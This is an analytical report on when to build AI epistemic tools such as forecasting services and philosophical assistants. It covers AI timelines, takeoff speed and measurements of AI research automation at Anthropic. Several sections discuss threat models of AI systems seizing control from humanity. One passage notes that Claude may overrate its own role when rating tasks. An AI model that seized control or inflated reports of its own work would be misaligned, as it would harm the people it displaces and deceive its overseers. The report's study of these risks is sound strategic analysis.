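A philosophical assistant might need 18 months of programming and 12 months of collecting expert judgements, and a small team might have time for only one of these jobs before AI automates research and development. If automation then makes programming 20 times as fast, a team that has already collected the judgements needs less than a month to finish, while a team that has done the programming still needs 12 months because the experts work no faster. Collecting the judgements first therefore saves about 11 months.

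The case for starting with the slow human work weakens as takeoff slows. If programming becomes only twice as fast, the first team needs nine months and the second still needs 12, so the saving falls to three months. If programming doesn't speed up at all, the team should do the programming first, because the judgements are then the shorter job to leave for later.

However, automation may come so soon that the important decisions are made before the tool is finished. In that case, a team that worked on programming may at least have a mediocre assistant to offer, while a team that collected data has only a dataset. Short timelines therefore favour slow work that is useful when half finished. For example, a year of recorded research discussions has some value even if the plan was to record for five years.

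AI might also learn to imitate expert judges well enough to replace them. Developers would still need some real judgements to check the imitations against, so this possibility is a better argument for a small, carefully made dataset than for none.

### If nobody provides the computing power

This preparation could be wasted if nobody with enough computing power uses it. In 2024, Finnveden could easily imagine AI companies working continuously on forecasting and strategic analysis, and just as easily imagine them using their AI almost entirely for technical research. He took this as a hint that outside efforts could influence which of these happens, but admitted that his uncertainty might only reflect ignorance.

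In the philosophical assistant example, the programming never speeds up if nobody provides the computing power. The team that collected judgements first then has 18 months of work left, while the team that did the programming first has 12. Collecting the judgements first is the better bet only if the chance of getting the computing power is above about 35% for a 20-fold speed-up, or above 67% for a twofold speed-up.

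A fast takeoff lowers the bar, but it may also make the computing power harder to get. A company that believes its rivals are months from superintelligence may be reluctant to give a philosophical assistant chips that it could use to keep up.

There is some reason for optimism because AI companies aren't the only possible source of computing power. Governments and large charities can buy it too. Anthropic and the funder Coefficient Giving supported Levine and colleagues' historical model with money and computing power, although a model of that size needs very little computing power by the standards of a leading AI company.

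The objection is weakest for forecasting, where companies already expect to make money. In misinformation tracking, somebody will probably spend the computing power whatever charities do, and public audits would be useful even if that somebody were a propagandist. Conceptual research is the hardest case, because it has few paying customers and depends most on preparation. Before spending a year on expert judgements, a funder could ask an AI company or a government to commit computing power in advance. If they all refused, the funder would have a good reason to start with the programming instead.

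## How much extra weight short timelines deserve

Leverage partly determines whether a team should spend 2027 collecting expert judgements or building something ministers can use immediately. Levin uses a multiplier of three for the years before 2029 and one third for the years after 2036. These multipliers were enough to rank a forecasting assistant above a public reliability system, but they are based on a repurposed survey, which is weak evidence for them.

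### The case for extra weight

Greenblatt, whose arguments Levin draws on, agreed in a reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, but he thought most people should still focus on the early ones. At the time, he put the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, so he considered early AI likely. But most of his argument concerns leverage, and someone who thought those odds too high could still give it some weight.

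Short timelines deserve extra weight partly because work that pays off on them is more neglected. If AI automates research in 2028, the people working on the problem today are a large share of everyone who will work on it before then. If that happens in 2040, governments and thousands of newcomers will have had years to join, so one more person today makes less difference. How far this applies depends on the tool. Several companies already compete to sell general forecasts, so another forecasting assistant isn't neglected even on a short timeline. But few people are paying to give opposition parties the same forecasts as ministers, a difference that a single multiplier for every tool would hide.

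AI that arrives soon is also easier to plan for. A team building for 2028, unlike one building for 2040, can guess which companies will lead, roughly how their models will work and which officials will be in office.

Greenblatt's next reason is that short timelines are riskier, and he thinks most work does more good where the risk is higher. Delaney describes how someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may expect most catastrophes to happen in the unusual cases where AI comes very early, and would do best to prepare for those cases. But Delaney also gives the opposite argument, that someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may see a real chance of success only if AI comes late, and would do better to prepare for that.

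Both arguments can follow from the same assumption. Suppose a project multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 1.1. If the chance of a good outcome was 50%, it rises by 2.4 percentage points. If the chance was 95%, it rises by only 0.4 points, and if it was 2%, by 0.2 points. The project helps most when the chance is near 50%. The higher risk in short timelines therefore increases leverage only if a good outcome isn't already close to hopeless. Greenblatt says this part of his argument is sensitive to his views on risk.

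He also expects people to think better about concrete, near-term problems. Cotton-Barratt was less sure which way psychology biases people, noting in 2015 that they like problems to be close and concrete, which could lead them to work too much on early AI. But people also hate looking silly, and somebody who spends twenty years preparing for an unlikely event will probably seem to have wasted them.

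Finally, Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes early. The two hypothetical tools from Levin's calculation fit this reasonably well. If AI has not transformed the world by 2029, the forecasting assistant's code will be out of date, but its team will have two years of scored forecasts and will know the officials who used them. If AI transforms the world in 2028, the public reliability system will have two years of records and hardly any readers.

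Harm can carry over too, though. A tool rushed out for 2028 might still have people's undeserved trust in 2035. And a team that persuaded ministers to prepare for 2028 may find them less willing to listen in 2033. Ord and Cotton-Barratt worry about this loss of credibility. The loss would be worse for a forecasting organisation than for most, because people go to it for accuracy.

### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

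In Forethought's January note on leverage, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill accept that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. But they argue that people who consider only these two points overlook important ones on the other side. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

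| Full automation by the end of | Who leads | State of the world | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Little use of AI by governments or by industries other than software; no binding international agreements | Rapid, mostly through better software |
| 2035 | Probably the United States, though perhaps a new company or a government project; possibly China | Governments, companies and the public have had about a decade to get used to AI | Probably slower |
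| 2045 | The United States or China, about equally likely | AI has long been part of the economy and society | Probably slower still |

They then separate two ways of doing good:

> Benefit of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover
>
> Benefit of improving the future = improvement in the future if there is no takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

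Their examples of the second kind of work are preventing AI-enabled coups and improving societal epistemics, which is close to what this report calls public epistemic health.

People who argue about leverage usually leave out one term in the first formula, the value of the future if a takeover is prevented. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a handful of people would control everything anyway. So even if work on early AI removes more risk, work on later AI could do more good by protecting a better future.

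Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be by multiplying four probabilities. On their scale, 0 is the value of the future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Each probability is conditional on there being no takeover and on things having gone well in the rows above it.

| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
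| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflect well and different groups reach good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

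MacAskill's numbers are far lower than Taylor's, mainly because he doubts that many powerful people will have good enough values. But the choice between dates depends only on the ratios between each author's numbers, and both rank 2035 first.

Suppose some work would cut takeover risk by one percentage point if automation came in 2035. By Taylor's estimate, that is worth 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027. To do as much good if automation came in 2027, the work would have to cut the risk by 0.0027 ÷ 0.21, or about 1.29 percentage points, which is 29% more. By MacAskill's estimates, it would have to cut the risk by 0.068 ÷ 0.044, or about 1.54 percentage points, which is 54% more.

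These figures treat the two dates as equally likely. For someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, Taylor's break-even ratio doubles to about 2.6. That is still below Levin's multiplier of three, so anyone who accepts that multiplier would keep working on takeover risk in the early scenario.

To be worth as much as work aimed at 2035, work aimed at 2045 would have to cut takeover risk by 93% more on Taylor's figures, or 58% more on MacAskill's. But Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to nearly 0.16, which would lower the 93% to about 75%.

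Power concentration shows why the middle date comes out best. Taylor thinks a quick takeoff would probably give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody else could resist it, and that somebody might then seize power there. If automation arrives in 2027, such a seizure accounts for about 19 percentage points of risk and a Chinese advantage for another 5. If it arrives in 2045, the American risk is only about 2 points, but the Chinese risk is 25. A tool that helped American voters notice a power grab would therefore address most of this danger with automation in 2027, but very little of it with automation in 2045.

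Taylor and MacAskill warn against relying on their numbers. They had expected the future to look better on longer timelines, and changed their minds largely because they realized they hadn't fully considered China's growing influence. A slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put short timelines first. They put more weight on the conceptual point that comparing timelines requires asking how good the future would be as well as how much risk the work removes.

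### Why builders and funders may disagree

Forethought also says that, to prevent takeover, researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start today should probably focus on short timelines, while funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. If AI comes in 2027, there will be too few trained people and well-prepared projects to absorb tens of billions of dollars. If it comes later, funders will have time to build organisations and may be able to pay for large amounts of controllable AI labour.

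The field's growth is another reason to give short timelines extra weight. The effective altruism movement, which provides much of the money for this work, has grown by about 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. A funder whose investments grew as fast as the field would still have the same share of the field's resources in 2035. If each doubling of total work adds the same chance of success, as Cotton-Barratt's first model assumes, diminishing returns would give that funder no reason to hurry. But researchers can't save this year's working hours for 2035, so neglectedness gives them a stronger reason than funders to focus on early AI.

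A foundation with a billion dollars and a person who already advises ministers could therefore agree on every forecast and still choose different tools. The adviser might spend 2027 getting a forecasting service into use. The foundation might also fund the service, because it costs little, but put most of its money into projects that take longer to grow.

### Where epistemic tools fit

Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on timelines of ten years or more for work that improves the future without affecting takeover risk. Taylor and MacAskill don't know whether people could achieve more through this work on longer timelines. People would have more money and a better understanding of the problems, but probably less influence over whoever was building the most advanced AI, especially if that was a government. Taylor and MacAskill lean toward longer timelines because humanity is more likely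 to avoid a takeover if AI comes late, and better public reasoning does no good after a takeover.

This advantage is modest. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% on a short timeline, a longer one can raise it to 100% at most, making the work at most 43% more valuable. The work could be more than twice as valuable only if takeover were more likely than not on the short timeline. Levin's threefold multiplier for early work would outweigh a 43% advantage, so Forethought's recommendation holds only if neglectedness makes much less difference to this kind of work.

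Greenblatt thinks the best counterargument to his view is that work on improving the future may have more leverage on long timelines. If it does, and if much of the work should go into improving the future, then fewer people should focus on short timelines. He doubts both premises, but says he is very uncertain.

Public tools also need years to build up records and an audience, but their low benefit scores for early periods already reflect that.

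Taylor and MacAskill also disagree about when people will most need help with their reasoning. The last probability in their calculation covers failures such as settling on values too early, suppressing important ideas or adopting ideas that corrupt people's values. Taylor gives the lowest chance of avoiding these failures for 2045, fearing that AI will by then have changed people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. MacAskill gives the lowest chance for 2027, though he says he is particularly unsure of these figures. Because they disagree about the probability that philosophical assistants and public fact-checking would be most likely to affect, their estimates give little guidance on when to build such tools.

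Many epistemic tools would also serve both aims. A forecasting service might help a minister avoid a takeover and notice that a general is preparing a coup. Taylor and MacAskill separate the two aims for simplicity but accept that many real strategies serve both.

Adding the aims together can change the answer. The next table uses Taylor's values of the future and made-up numbers for the other inputs. In this example, the service reduces takeover risk more if AI comes early, but improves the future more if AI comes late, because more institutions have learned to use the service by then.

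| Forecasting service | Automation in 2027 | Automation in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding takeover | 70% | 85% |
| Value of the future without takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Cut in takeover risk | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Improvement in the future without takeover | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Benefit from preventing takeover | 0.0021 | 0.0014 |
| Benefit from improving the future | 0.0007 | 0.0017 |
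| Total benefit | 0.0028 | 0.0031 |

A funder who cared only about preventing takeover would find the service 50% more valuable in the early scenario than in the later one, but a funder who counted both aims would find it slightly more valuable in the later one. The label "societal epistemics" therefore isn't enough to determine which timeline a tool suits, and its builders have to estimate its effect on each aim.

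### Planning for the whole range

Ord accepts much of the argument for preparing for early AI, but objects to treating early arrival as the only possibility. In the spring, Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next and 37% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

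Ord's main example in Forethought's essay is writing a book. Planning, writing and publishing a book and waiting for it to influence people takes about five years, so he once thought he no longer had time to write another. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time and making the book too late, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline.

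By the same reasoning, a provenance database that needs five years to become useful would keep about 80% of its value under Ord's odds, but about 50% under Greenblatt's if full automation of AI research counts as the deadline. The database is therefore only 1.6 times as valuable under Ord's odds. Levin's multipliers differ ninefold between the earliest and latest periods, so a disagreement about leverage can easily matter more than this one about dates.

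Ord's 80% is a little high for a tool because it assumes that all the benefits arrive in year five. A database would deliver its benefits over many years, and the chance that transformative AI has come first keeps rising. If the database were equally useful every year from 2031 to 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI, it would keep roughly 65% of its value. This calculation assumes the database would be worth nothing after transformative AI, though it would probably still have some value.

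Neglectedness is a second reason to discount later work. Ord concedes that work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the chance of being too late. Ignoring neglectedness, a five-year project with a 20% chance of being too late has to be 1.25 times as good as an immediate one. If neglectedness also makes immediate work three times as valuable, the five-year project has to be 3.75 times as good.

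That is a high bar, but some projects would clear it. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to pay off would still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. His examples of slow projects include Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give more to effective charities, and which more than 10,000 people have since joined. Another is AI governance, which was barely a field ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that slow projects can have very large effects, but Ord chose successes, so they are weak evidence of how often such projects work.

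A funder can plan for the whole range of timelines without choosing whatever feels safest. Ord's list of common mistakes in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) includes choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one that maximises impact. In the invented scores used earlier, the forecasting assistant falls at most 10 points behind the public system in any period, and the public system falls at most 9 points behind the assistant. A funder who cared only about minimising the worst regret would therefore choose the public system, even if nearly all the important decisions fell before 2029.

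Waiting for better forecasts won't help much either. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when there will only be time for crude responses.

### What a mixed portfolio would contain

Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that people should specialise. Some would prepare for AI that arrives next year and others for AI that arrives after 2040, so the community covers the range and no one person has to. Delaney similarly suggests that staff at AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. Cotton-Barratt also preferred separate efforts for early and late AI over a search for one strategy that handles both.

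This makes sense for money because of diminishing returns. Suppose Greenblatt's weights are right, with 15% of decision importance before 2029, 45% in 2029–2036 and 40% after that. Suppose also that other people will spend $5 million on epistemic tools for the first period, $30 million for the second and $80 million for the third, and that every doubling of spending on a period improves its decisions by the same amount. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to the period's weight divided by the spending on it, which is 15 ÷ 5 = 3 for the first period, 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5 for the second and 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5 for the third.

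A new funder should put its first $5 million entirely into tools for the years before 2029, although those years have the smallest share of important decisions. That would bring spending on those tools to $10 million, and an extra dollar would then be worth 1.5 in either of the first two periods. After that, the funder should spend $3 on the second period for every $1 on the first. It shouldn't also apply Levin's multipliers in full, because they partly account for neglectedness, which the spending figures already cover.

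For epistemic tools, the whole portfolio might look like this:

| Purpose | Possible contents | Reason to start now |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions before 2029 | Forecasts on AI questions for ministers, opposition parties and AI companies, with help for staff in using them | Later funders can't do this work |
| Decisions in 2029–2036 | Provenance tracing that starts with the most cited sources; context notes that AI writes and readers judge | The tools need an audience before the decisions come |
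| Decisions after 2036 | A reliability tracker; research on how to evaluate philosophical arguments | Records, trust and expertise take years to build up |
| Decisions in most periods | Public tests of AI models for bias and flattery; carefully dated archives | They are useful early and can support later tools |

The last row is especially relevant to anyone who is very unsure about dates. The reader who proposed a grid of projects and timelines to Delaney pointed out that a project with high leverage in every column would be an unusually good bet. Public tests come closest, because AI companies can respond to them within months and the organisation running them can write new ones for each generation of models.

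The long-term projects would also need a different design from the short-term ones. Ord points out that a nine-year wait could bring new leading companies, new AI methods and a very different political order. A forecasting service for 2028 can reasonably depend on one company's model and a few officials' goodwill. A reliability tracker for 2038 should be able to move its records to new models and websites, and shouldn't adjust its ratings to please whichever government is in power when it starts.

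How a funder should divide the next dollar depends on what others are already doing, and people disagree about that. In a January comment on *Propose a debate topic* (2026), Ord called the community's hedge against early AI "more of a full-on bet". One reply to his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed this, because its author had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than AI alignment if AI came soon. In *Timelines to what?*, Levin wasn't sure that the field's current allocation was far from what his weights implied. Delaney suggests measuring how much effort goes to each timeline. For epistemic tools, a funder could start by listing who is paying for each row of the portfolio, because the next grant should go to early tools if the reply is right and to slower ones if Ord is.

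## How much time takeoff would leave for using the tools

Even a well-chosen mix of tools is useful only while people still have important decisions to make. The time for using strong epistemic tools therefore starts when AI is good enough to power them and ends when people no longer make the decisive choices. It might end because AI systems seize control, or because people hand over decisions they can no longer follow.

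Takeoff would leave more time for using some tools than others, because some can be built sooner. Today's models can power a useful forecasting service, but a good philosophical assistant may not be possible until AI does most research and development. Suppose AI automates its own research at the end of 2027 and takes over the decisive choices from humans nine months later. Officials who adopt the forecasting service at the end of 2026 could use it for 21 months. If the philosophical assistant takes three months to build after automation and three more to reach its users, they could use it for only three months.

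With a three-year takeoff, the forecasting service could be used for 48 months, a little over twice as long, and the assistant for 30 months, ten times as long. The length of takeoff therefore matters most for tools that don't work yet.

### What AI might change first

Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and their colleague Oliver Sourbut think people who plan for advanced AI pay too little attention to which large changes will come first. In Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), they argue that knowing the order would be at least as useful for planning as knowing AI timelines, and sketch three hypothetical paths.

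In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a rapid intelligence explosion. Governments and companies then face superintelligence with roughly the institutions they have now. The priority is to prepare to automate safety research. It may also be worth trying to prepare a coordinated slowdown, which would lengthen the critical period. Preparation for most other changes can wait, because superintelligent AI could help with them.

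In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents take on larger tasks and speed up growth in many industries. Research also speeds up but still needs people. Many workers lose their jobs, a few people become extremely rich, and society learns by trial and error how to handle AI agents with roughly human abilities. The intelligence explosion comes later, when AI is a much bigger political issue and different groups may be in power. Priorities in this scenario include legal and technical rules for AI agents, and keeping liberal governments relevant and legitimate.

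On the "epistemics first" path, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it does anything more dramatic. It works in the background of platforms people already use. Anyone with the right systems can understand the strategic situation better than anyone can today, and large groups may be able to deliberate together. Forethought recommends laying the groundwork now for ambitious coordination on more advanced AI, and relying less on plans that assume people will keep making collective decisions as they do today.

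Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the research-tool company Elicit, gives an example of such coordination in the company's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on a talk from October 2025. The Decision Mate project is working on an AI mediator that talks to every member of a group in parallel, passes on relevant information and looks for a decision they can all accept. If something like this worked for governments, they might be able to negotiate treaties that seem too complicated today. But AI assistants that misled their users could leave people less able to cooperate, so Forethought also wants ways to measure which tools deserve trust.

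### Why the fastest path can make tools less valuable

Tools for good judgement would have little chance to improve decisions during a silent intelligence explosion, even though those decisions would matter enormously. Few officials would be used to consulting them, and the best tools would appear during the explosion, when a month's delay could make a forecast useless.

Epistemic tools would also be less valuable after the intelligence explosion, because an aligned superintelligence could give better advice than any tool from 2027, and a misaligned one might leave people with nothing to decide. So on this path, most of a tool's value comes from helping people slow the explosion down or align the resulting AI.

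According to Forethought's January note on timelines, a slower takeoff would give institutions more warning of each problem and make them more likely to have AI labour under human control to help solve it. The extra time should help most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming. Taylor and MacAskill rank catastrophes such as pandemics first, followed by concentration of power, damage to public reasoning and the corruption of human values.

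Some tools could still be very valuable on the fastest path. A trusted forecast of AI progress might persuade governments to agree to slow down before takeoff begins, which would give every other tool more time. During takeoff, the heads of the leading AI company would need a tool to help them judge whether their AI's safety research was sound. Both tools would have to work early for a small number of people, so there is little reason on this path to build a public reliability tracker that needs years to find an audience.

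AI companies already plan to use AI during this period to solve the problems AI creates. Cotra explained in an interview with Wiblin that they would redirect a substantial share of their AI labour from speeding up AI to protective work. Cotra thinks people should use the time before this "crunch time" for work that inherently takes a long time to prepare, which would include the slow inputs that automated research and development cannot quickly replace.

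### Could the order be changed?

Forethought doubts that the silent path deserves as much attention as it gets. Today's AI already seems close to what other large changes would require, and technology rarely advances in one big jump. People can also adopt a technology suddenly once it is good enough. Forethought accepts that work on the silent path would be neglected and so could be influential, but thinks people are often badly placed to help. It also suspects that the path gets too much attention because it is easy to picture a world like today's with superintelligence added.

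Evidence from 2026 partly supports the silent path. AI has sped up AI research a great deal, while many people see much less change in their own work. Dwarkesh Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) discusses a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the acceleration Patel describes. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities they would need to automate most white-collar jobs. If AI can automate AI research without those abilities, an intelligence explosion could start before most workplaces have changed much.

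Takeoff would hardly come without warning, though. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic said automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and urged governments to act. So governments could hear about the danger well before they had the tools or institutions to deal with it.

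Forethought thinks it may be possible to change the order. Funders could speed up technologies that help society cope but contribute little to superintelligence, such as coordination tools, and promote their adoption. This is most worthwhile if the silent path is fairly likely but not certain. Releasing one tool a few months early would not be enough to change the path, though, because new tools change how society makes decisions only if enough people use them.

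Like short timelines, the earliest changes deserve extra attention because they are easier to predict and people who join later can't work on them. But Forethought adds that some later changes need early preparation, so the earliest change isn't necessarily the best one to work on.

The most worrying objection is that whoever gets powerful epistemic tools first could use them to seize power. A commenter on Lizka Vaintrob's Effective Altruism Forum post introducing the essay imagined an authoritarian government with exclusive access to a system for strategic insight. The government could use the system to plan how to stay in power permanently, without needing to mislead the public, and outsiders might never learn that the system existed.

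Vaintrob shared the worry and replied that who can access and who adopts the tools matters as well as how they work. Another reply suggested that wide access might let the tools counter their own misuse. Checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than devising one that does, which should help defenders if they can see the proposal. But a schemer could disguise it so that defenders wouldn't know what to check for. Better coordination could also help a small group collude against everyone else.

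A fast takeoff makes this objection stronger. A government that gets a tool six months before its opponents has an exclusive advantage for a sixth of a three-year takeoff, but for all of a six-month one. Funders who expect a fast takeoff therefore have more reason to arrange shared access before the tools become powerful.

### How long takeoff might last

Stuhlmüller suggests that people have "maybe 6-12 months?" between AI taking over AI research and superintelligence. He gave no calculation. He was describing a picture he thought many people already had, to an audience that expected powerful AI soon. The estimate assumes that AI greatly speeds up progress once it does the research. If it is right, people would have little time to adopt new tools after AI research is automated, so Elicit's post urges them to get adoption well under way before then.

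In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel also predicts that automating AI research will squeeze so much progress into one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field soon afterwards. He expects AI to reach that level by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. His main evidence is mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems by working persistently and connecting ideas from different fields.

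Patel thinks these strengths matter even more in AI research, because companies mainly want methods that work and can do without new theory. He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented it two years earlier, using ideas already available. AI might find many such missed opportunities. But testing a new way to train large models can take many chips, whereas checking a proof takes little computing power.

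Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives an even shorter possible schedule. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimates a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows development, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. That year would have to include both the remaining progress toward automation and the takeoff, so the takeoff could last only months.

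How long takeoff lasts also depends on which of the feedback loops Forethought describes is driving it. An AI system that finds a better training method could help develop its successor without new equipment. A better chip design has to be manufactured first, and a large increase in chip production needs new factories. An early takeoff would rely mostly on software, so it would probably be quick.

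Even a software loop could slow down. Suppose superintelligence is five doublings of AI capability away, and the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, all five take about 17 months. If they all take equally long, the total is two and a half years. If each takes 30% longer than the last, the total is about four and a half years, which could be long enough for new chip factories to speed up progress again.

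The dispute is largely about which of these cases is realistic. A software-only explosion requires AI's ability to find improvements to grow faster than the difficulty of finding them. Erdil points out that the loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude without more chips or much new real-world data, and he doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Patel puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%.

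The remaining 80% includes both slow takeoffs and futures in which AI has not automated research by 2029 and takeoff has yet to begin. A funder who wants to know how long people could use a tool after automation would have to ask Erdil about that separately.

Shortages of computing power could matter even if AI makes researchers much faster. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) explains that progress depends on computing power and data as well as research work, but AI assistance directly speeds up only the research work. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first. Doubling overall progress therefore takes far more than doubling the speed of research work.

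Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic's estimate implied about 40 times as fast, which Redwood considered much too high.

Suppose every fivefold increase in the speed of research work doubles the pace of progress, and AI eventually makes the work 100 times as fast. Progress would then be about 7.3 times as fast, and ten years of progress would take about 16 months. If each doubling needed a 40-fold increase, progress would be only 2.4 times as fast, and the same ten years of progress would take just over four years. People who agree on when AI will automate research and how fast it will work could still disagree by almost three years about how long the tools will be useful.

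### What measures of automation can show about speed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. The figures come from about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic sampled from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated them on a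 scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, so the figures would be too high if Claude tends to overrate its own role.

The 26% figure is a share of work, not a speedup. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, the whole job would take 74% as long, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the remaining work, the job would go 2.7 times as fast. By Redwood's guess about how research speed affects progress, a 2.7-fold speedup would make overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

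The last few percentage points of automation could matter more than the first 26. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the job would be ten times as fast. At 99%, it would be 100 times as fast. Human work can therefore limit progress until AI does nearly all of the job. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of AI-written code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026.

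More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's code output to estimate how much AI helps its researchers. A commenter on his model describes a company that uses AI to test many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months still suggests that automation could come soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But the date depends on the assumed curve. If February's figure was 1% and the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If the share instead follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it reaches 92% by February 2027. The hardest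 tasks may also take much longer to automate than either curve implies.

METR's assessment of Anthropic measures speed more directly, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

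*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the assessment most relevant to how long takeoff would last.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On three measures, these models jumped ahead and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, but a fourth measure showed no acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, although it attributes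 most of the current acceleration to AI.

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automated research as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra concludes from her reading of METR's report that it already has. Passing the threshold shows that AI is speeding up research now. But at a constant doubled pace, ten years of progress would still take five years, so the pace would have to keep rising for takeoff to last only months.

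Better measurements may not show in time whether an intelligence explosion is coming. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that one may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. CSET wants governments and researchers to have better access to indicators of automation, because the evidence now depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

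Progress on epistemic tools also depends on how much of the new research capacity goes into them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the question of whether protective capabilities such as forecasting would improve as quickly as dangerous ones. Anthropic has started to report how it divides computing power between AI development and safety research, but notes that safety research usually needs much less than training a leading model. The same is probably true of many epistemic tools. A company could tell outsiders more by reporting how much AI labour it uses for forecasting, fact-checking and similar work, and whether that amount rises as AI takes over more of its research.

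## Whether the tools are good enough and adopted fast enough

Epistemic tools improve decisions only once they work well and people use them, however much AI labour goes into building them. The case for building now depends heavily on how long that takes. Quality is no longer much of an obstacle for ordinary forecasting questions, but there is much less evidence on how soon officials and the public will rely on the tools.

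### How AI forecasters compare with experts

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the most direct test, a series of tournaments called FutureEval. Metaculus gives the same questions to AI bots and to ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", and hides the Pros' answers from the bots. It then combines the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on other questions and compares the result with the Pros' combined forecast.

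On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability), where both probabilities are the ones given to the actual outcome. If the Pros gave an event 80%, the bots gave it 75%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.80), or about −6.5. A score of zero means the two did equally well.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, has the latest comparison. The last column of this table converts each average score into a typical shortfall, as if every question were yes-or-no.

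| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Shortfall in the probability bots gave to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% |
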